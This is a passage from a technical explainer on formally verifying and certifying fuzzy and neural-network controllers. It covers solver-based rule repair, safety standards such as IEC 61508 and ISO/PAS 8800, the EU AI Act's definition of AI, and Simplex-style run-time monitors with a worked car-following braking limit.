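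The tree has 150 rules, divided among small systems with two inputs each. One system ranks the soldiers for healing, and three together decide whether the tank should fire. A single rule base with all ten inputs and four outputs would have needed 39,062,500 rules, too many for the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. Using four words per input instead of five reduced this to about 4.2 million rules, which fit in memory, but this version performed much worse after the same amount of training. Merging only the tank's three systems into one, with 625 rules, gave a slightly better final score, but the team kept them separate because the small systems were easier to verify and explain.

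Simulated evolution tuned the tree over 9,000 short battles. The team then used JKind, a program that checks logical properties, to test four requirements:

| Requirement | Result after training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Give low priority to healing a healthy soldier who isn't under attack | refuted | changed one rule's conclusion |
| Don't aim at a nearly dead enemy that another soldier has already targeted | proved | none needed |
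| Don't fire the tank near a weakened soldier unless the shot would do very high damage | refuted | lowered the conclusions of one small system |
| Never fire the tank if the shot would hurt any friendly soldier | refuted | retuned the tank's rules by hand |

The first repair was simple. JKind found a case in which a soldier in perfect health and under no attack had a healing priority of 0.3, above the limit of 0.25. Only one rule applied fully to this case, and Ernest and colleagues changed its output from "low" to "very low". The faults in the tank's rules took more work, because three systems contributed to each decision and several changes could have corrected it. The team changed the system that rates how safe a shot is, so that its words would keep a sensible meaning.

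The third requirement protected soldiers whose health was between 15 and 40 per cent, but not those below 15. In a test battle, the tank killed one of its own soldiers who was nearly dead, without breaking any requirement. The fourth requirement closed this gap, but when attackers crowded around a soldier, the tank held its fire as required, and the whole force lost the battle as a result.

None of the proofs covers how units move or how much damage they take, so they guarantee individual decisions but not the units' survival. All three authors worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the toolkit they used, and neither the software nor the trained tree is public. The study shows that this cycle of proof and repair can work on a fuzzy tree, but it can't show that the same process would have been harder with a neural network, because none was tested.

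### What readable rules add to a proof

Z3 and JKind work only on the numbers behind "low" and "very high", so swapping the two labels would not change their results.

Fuzzy controllers can still be easier to verify because of their structure. The pendulum controller uses triangular sets and a weighted average, so engineers know in advance where its 36 pieces begin and end, whereas a solver has to find the pieces of a neural network. This advantage depends on the design and on having few inputs. A fuzzy controller with dozens of inputs may have far too many pieces to check. Current verifiers can also easily check a neural controller if it has only two inputs and a small network.

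Readable rules become useful once the solver has found a bad case. The healing fault was traced to one rule, a person could see why that rule was wrong, and changing one word corrected it. Reluplex also returned exact encounters in which the collision-avoidance networks broke a requirement, but no single weight in those networks encodes a rule such as "when the intruder is far away, turn". Engineers would have to retrain the network with the encounter added and prove every requirement again.

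Part of this benefit comes from dividing the task, not from writing the rules in words. Changing the healing rules couldn't affect the tank because the two were separate systems, and separate small networks for healing and firing would have given the same protection. Even with readable rules, fixing the faults in the tank's decisions took judgement about which of several numbers to change. The benefit is probably greatest when a bad case involves only a few rules in one small system, as the healing fault did.

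### Where the proof stops

A proof about a closed loop applies only to the model of the plant. The pendulum model, for instance, has no delay between measuring the angle and applying the torque. With the conventional controller's settings, a delay of just over 0.04 seconds would make the loop unstable, and a camera that records 30 images a second already takes 0.033 seconds per image. Z3's proof that this controller never pushes the wrong way would still be correct, because that property concerns only the torque formula.

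The program that runs may also differ from the one that engineers verified. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. Cordeiro and colleagues describe work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs for which the rounded network broke a property that a verifier had proved for the exact one. The same problem can affect a fuzzy controller, though rounding errors have less room to build up in a short calculation. The verifier can have bugs too. One remedy is to have it output a proof that a much simpler program can check step by step, which the verifier Marabou already does for some networks.

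The hardest gap is a property that nobody can write down. "The torque has the same sign as the error" is a mathematical statement, but "this is a pedestrian" isn't, because no formula picks out all the images that show one. Engineers usually substitute a narrower property that they can state. For a given photograph x̂, a network f and small limits ε and δ, it is

if the distance between x and x̂ is at most ε, the distance between f(x) and f(x̂) is at most δ.

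This rules out many adversarial examples near that photograph. But a network that labelled every image "other" would also satisfy the property, and a good network might satisfy it for a million photographs and still miss a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the data a network will meet in use usually can't be defined precisely, so specifications cover small regions around known examples instead. Engineers who proved a property of a highway-driving network had to add a monitor to check during operation whether the proof's assumptions still held.

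Fuzzy rules that depend on a camera have the same gap, since a proof that they always brake for a detected pedestrian does not cover pedestrians the perception program misses.

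## From 2018: approving trained components and guarding them in operation

Before they approve safety software, regulators mostly ask where each part of the program came from, and seldom ask for a mathematical proof. In aviation, which is especially strict about tracing code, developers follow a standard called DO-178C. They write down what the software has to do, divide this into detailed requirements, and link every piece of code to the requirement it fulfils and to the tests that check it. They have to remove or explain any code that fulfils no requirement.

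Testing alone would take too long to show that a safety function is reliable enough. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. A level 2 function that works continuously should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or 342 years on one machine. Under the standards, approval therefore also depends on how carefully engineers developed the program.

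### Tracing a rule and tracing a weight

A hand-written fuzzy rule fits this system well. The requirement "reduce the heat when the pressure is too high and still rising" leads to one rule, which engineers can test with a few readings. They also have to justify the numbers, for example by citing the boiler's rated pressure to explain where "high" begins. But if ANFIS has moved the centre of "high" from 10 to 9.9, the only justification for 9.9 is that it reduced the error.

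Every weight in a neural network has this problem. In the toy network that learned to steer left, a single image raised one weight from 0.5 to 0.571. The new value cannot be traced to any requirement, and nobody can test the weight separately because it contributes to the response to every image.

Developers of the most critical aircraft software also have to show that their tests exercised every decision in the code. A neural network's code is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single image may run nearly all of it, and full coverage tells them very little. A fuzzy controller's code can be a short loop too, but engineers can at least check which rules fired during the tests, as Tong and colleagues did for the Norwich sewage works.

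Tracing links every rule to a reason, but it doesn't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. Each of the Norwich rules had a sensible purpose, so they would probably have passed such a review despite what they left out.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a trade-off in which written logic is often easier to verify and learning typically scales better. Learning can also add to the conventional software around the controller. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared conventional and learned versions of eight control systems, including a lane-keeping assistant and a wind turbine. On average, the design diagrams of the learned versions had 25.7 per cent more core blocks and 20.5 per cent more connections, which adds to the work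 of tracing and testing them.

### What the industrial standards allow

Since August 2000, the international standard IEC 61131-7 (IEC, 2000) has defined a language for programming fuzzy control on the programmable controllers that run factory machinery, so that engineers can move a rule base between manufacturers' tools. A program in this language contains the membership functions and the rules. It also specifies the method that turns the merged conclusions into one command, because the result depends on that choice. The programmer can set a default output for when no rule fires. The standard defines what a fuzzy program means but does not establish whether it is safe, so a fuzzy controller in a safety function still has to meet IEC 61508.

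The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from early 2018, says the standard lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" above level 1 and neither recommends it nor advises against it at level 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says AI was previously "forbidden" in industry. That is too strong, because developers may use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it to the assessor. The entry in the standard is also narrower than either summary, since it concerns AI that corrects faults and was probably not written with networks that recognise pedestrians in mind.

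The advice in *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, probably doesn't cover a hand-written fuzzy controller. The paper defines AI as software for problems "it was not specifically programmed for", whereas Mamdani's rules were programmed specifically for a boiler.

Newer documents sort the technology by how well engineers can check it. A joint ISO and IEC technical report from 2024, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), defines three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional measures, and nobody can yet name a sufficient set of measures for class III. According to the report's introduction, if science already understands how the inputs determine the output, a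 model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy the safety requirements, but this is hard to demonstrate otherwise. A small fuzzy pressure controller looks like class I, and a network that finds pedestrians in camera images looks like class II at best. The introduction also warns that repeated training on common cases can bias a model against rare but real ones, much as ALVINN learned to steer by the grass.

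The third edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. According to the draft in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the standard will apply on its own to class I software, and together with extra requirements from a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The extra requirements may take longer, because the part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

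Railways are more cautious. Their software standard, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning among its techniques, but iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment that would encourage their use in areas not critical to safety.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for carmakers in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard, and supplements the existing car standards on faults and on unsafe behaviour that occurs without a fault. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the trained component, specify what its data must contain, test the result, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the component after release. They don't have to give a reason for each of the component's weights.

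The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar approach, which it calls learning assurance. A requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain" leads to a requirement on the data, such as a minimum number of rainy images from different airports, and to a test on images that the network has not seen. EASA published guidance in 2021 for machine learning systems that assist a person, and extended it in 2024 to systems that share decisions with one. In November 2025 it published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, which covers learning from labelled and unlabelled data. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for developers since 2019. The standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in 2025.

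Tracing data is a reasonable but weaker substitute for tracing weights. An inspector can confirm that the rainy images exist and that the network passed its test, but not that the network relies on the runway itself rather than on something that usually lies beside runways.

### Fuzzy controllers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined "to automatically execute operations". That seems to exclude a hand-written fuzzy controller, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make this less certain.

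The guidelines exclude classical rules of thumb and programs that follow fixed human-written rules without machine learning or logical inference. They include systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, and name early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. They don't mention fuzzy controllers, which share features with both groups. The steam engine's rules convert two readings directly into a heat setting, so they are probably outside the definition. CADIAG-2, the Viennese diagnosis program, is almost certainly inside it. MD-Logic, whose dosing rules came from doctors, could be classified either way.

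A controller that learned its behaviour from data generally counts legally as AI, whether it is a neural network or a fuzzy system trained with ANFIS. The definition deliberately includes how people built the system, so two controllers that compute the same function can have a different legal status.

The guidelines make an exception for learned models that only speed up established optimisation methods with similar performance, giving weather simulation and satellite bandwidth as examples. The University of Virginia's insulin network was also a faster copy of an optimiser, so a manufacturer could try to claim the exception. A network that doses insulin is unlikely to fall outside the Act this way, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

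Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025) dates the first draft of the guidelines to 6 February 2025. A day later, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The objection is still fair for fuzzy control. The final version, adopted in July 2025, isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

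For most controllers the question has little practical effect, because the Act places no requirements on most AI systems. The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, including certain safety components. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety laws. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to those laws. A hand-written controller has to meet ordinary product-safety law whether or not it counts as AI.

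### A simple program that can overrule the network

Because the network is difficult to approve, engineers can put the safety requirement on simpler components around it. The trained controller generates each command, and a run-time monitor checks it against a stated limit. If the command would break the limit, a simple fallback controller takes over, for example by braking. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name Simplex. The monitor and the fallback can be short conventional programs in which every line traces to a requirement. The network then only has to work well enough that the fallback is rarely needed.

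The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed, so it has to check whether the car could still stop after carrying out the proposed command. The reactivity constraint at the MIT reactor worked the same way.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derive such a limit for a car that follows another on a straight lane. Let v be the speed of the car and u the speed of the one ahead. The car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the one ahead may brake at up to B. The controller decides at least every T seconds and now proposes an acceleration a, which is negative for braking. As long as the car would still be moving after T seconds, the clear distance between the two must be more than

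v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + (1 + a/b) · (vT + aT²/2)

The first term is the car's own stopping distance, and the second is that of the car ahead. The last term is the distance lost while the car carries out the command for T seconds before full braking begins.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), b is 5 and B is 8 metres per second squared, and T is one second. The car behind needs 90 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 56.25, so the basic distance is 33.75 metres.

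| Proposed command | Ground lost first | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 0 m | 33.75 m |
| Hold the speed | 30 m | 63.75 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 43.4 m | 77.15 m |

At 70 metres, the monitor accepts the network's command to hold speed but rejects its command to accelerate at 2. At 60 metres, it rejects both commands and applies the brakes.

The limit protects a trip of any length. If the fallback would work now, and the monitor approves only commands after which the fallback would still work T seconds later, then the fallback would work at the next decision and at every decision after that.

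### The KeYmaera X highway study

Prebet and colleagues proved this argument with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about machines whose computers make decisions while their physical parts keep moving. The proof holds for any braking rates and reaction time, even if these vary during the trip. A matching proof covers the case where another car follows the first, and the fallback is to accelerate.

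They then trained a neural network to brake, hold its speed or accelerate in a highway simulator, and used the limit in three ways:

- As a monitor, it replaced every forbidden command with braking.
- As a shield, it removed the forbidden commands and let the network choose its favourite among the rest.
- Before any driving, a verifier used it to search for every situation in which the network would choose a forbidden command.

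The unprotected network drove well in the simulator's ordinary traffic. But when the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had only its guaranteed braking, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With either the monitor or the shield there were no crashes, and the average score rose from 5.4 to 16.5, presumably because a crash ends the run.

The search took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of situations in which the network broke the limit. Starting the simulator from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes. The network had evidently not learned to brake in time, because cars in its training traffic rarely made emergency stops.

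Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network in traffic where emergency stops were common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs from random starts with a braking car ahead. The verifier still returned 11,059 regions, and simulations from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking ahead. A network can thus pass 1,000 random tests and still crash from many other starting points. These counts don't show that the second network was worse than the first, because the second search included up to five cars and the first only two.

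In 221 of these crashes, the car would have crashed in the simulator even if it had braked, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator moves the cars in small time steps, and the errors from each step had accumulated. With finer steps, the crashes under braking disappeared.

A more worrying difference between the simulator and the written specification was that, in the simulator's standard setting, the command "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 when told to brake, and would speed up. A monitor that relied on the command's name would have approved acceleration as braking. Prebet and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks with commands that set the acceleration directly. The fuzzy burner controller had the same kind of fault after training swapped "low" and "medium".

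None of the 1,000 runs ended in a crash, but all of them started from positions in which braking could still prevent one. The shield normally acts only when the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. The simulator departed from those assumptions so often that the shield would have been off most of the time, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed this check. The proof still holds for their model, but it doesn't cover the simulator, where the evidence is the 1,000 runs.

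### Wrong measurements

The proof assumes that the car's measurements of the other car's position and speed are exact. Suppose the two cars in the worked example are 60 metres apart, but the perception program reports 70. The monitor approves holding the speed, because it correctly calculates that this needs a gap of only 63.75 metres. If the car ahead now brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 56.25 metres, so the following car has 116.25 metres in which to stop. The following car needs 120 metres, 30 before it starts braking and 90 while braking, so it hits the other car at about 22 km/h.

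Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. If the distance may be wrong by up to 10 metres, the monitor subtracts 10 from every reading, so it treats a reading of 70 metres as 60 and brakes. This margin doesn't help when the perception program misses the other car altogether, or treats a moving person as stationary, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as radar, reduces this danger, as long as the same rain or glare doesn't cause errors in both systems.

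Monitors catch faults when their measurements are good. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm, designed to grasp space debris, that engineers checked against 20 requirements. Run-time monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, and trials on real hardware exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

The fallback must also suit the situation. Braking is usually safe for a car on an open road, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. In another of Farrell and colleagues' cases, a drone that inspects underground mines has to retrace its path and land when it loses its signal, without hitting the walls or a person. An insulin pump can stop delivery, but if it stops too readily, the patient's glucose stays high for hours.

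### The price of caution

A strict limit reduces performance even when every measurement is right. In the example, the car has to stay almost 64 metres behind the one ahead to hold its speed, slightly more than the 60 metres of the two-second rule. With cars five metres long, a lane at this spacing carries about 1,570 cars an hour, compared with around 2,000 in a busy motorway lane. Other drivers will also move into the gap. A car that cuts in 20 metres ahead can leave the monitor with no command that meets the limit, and the single-lane proof doesn't cover this.

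More frequent decisions recover most of the loss. If the controller decides every tenth of a second, holding the speed between decisions adds 3 metres to the required distance instead of 30. The distance is then 36.75 metres, and the lane could carry about 2,590 cars an hour. Assuming that the car ahead brakes more gently would also shorten the distance, but the guarantee would then fail whenever its driver braked harder than assumed.

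### Fuzzy or sharp limits

A monitor that compares a distance with a fixed threshold of 63.75 metres seems to reintroduce the abrupt change in behaviour that fuzzy sets remove. The car holds its speed at 64 metres and brakes hard at 63. Fuzzy rules could blend the two responses, giving the fallback more influence as the distance shrinks.

Blending can break the limit, though. Suppose the distance is 50 metres, the network commands acceleration at 2 and the fallback commands braking at 5. If the two are weighted equally, the car brakes at 1.5, but the proof's formula requires at least 2.2.

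The sharp limit can itself give a smooth response if the monitor calculates the highest acceleration it allows and reduces the network's command to that value when necessary:

| Distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 70 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 60 m | −0.6 m/s² |
| 50 m | −2.2 m/s² |
| 40 m | −3.9 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | −5 m/s² |

The car now brakes a little harder with every metre, without any fuzzy sets, and every command stays within the proved limit. For the limit, ordinary arithmetic works better than fuzzy rules. It is exact and takes one line of code, which engineers can trace to the requirement not to hit the car ahead.

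Fuzzy rules can still be useful around the limit. They can begin to slow the car gently at 90 metres, so that the monitor seldom has to act. They can also set the safety margin. An experienced test driver might say that the distance readings are poor in heavy rain and worse in spray from a lorry, and a few rules could turn this into an extra 5 metres for rain or 15 for spray. If these rules can only add to the engineers' fixed minimum margin, a badly written one may slow the car needlessly, but it can't make the monitor approve a command it would otherwise reject.
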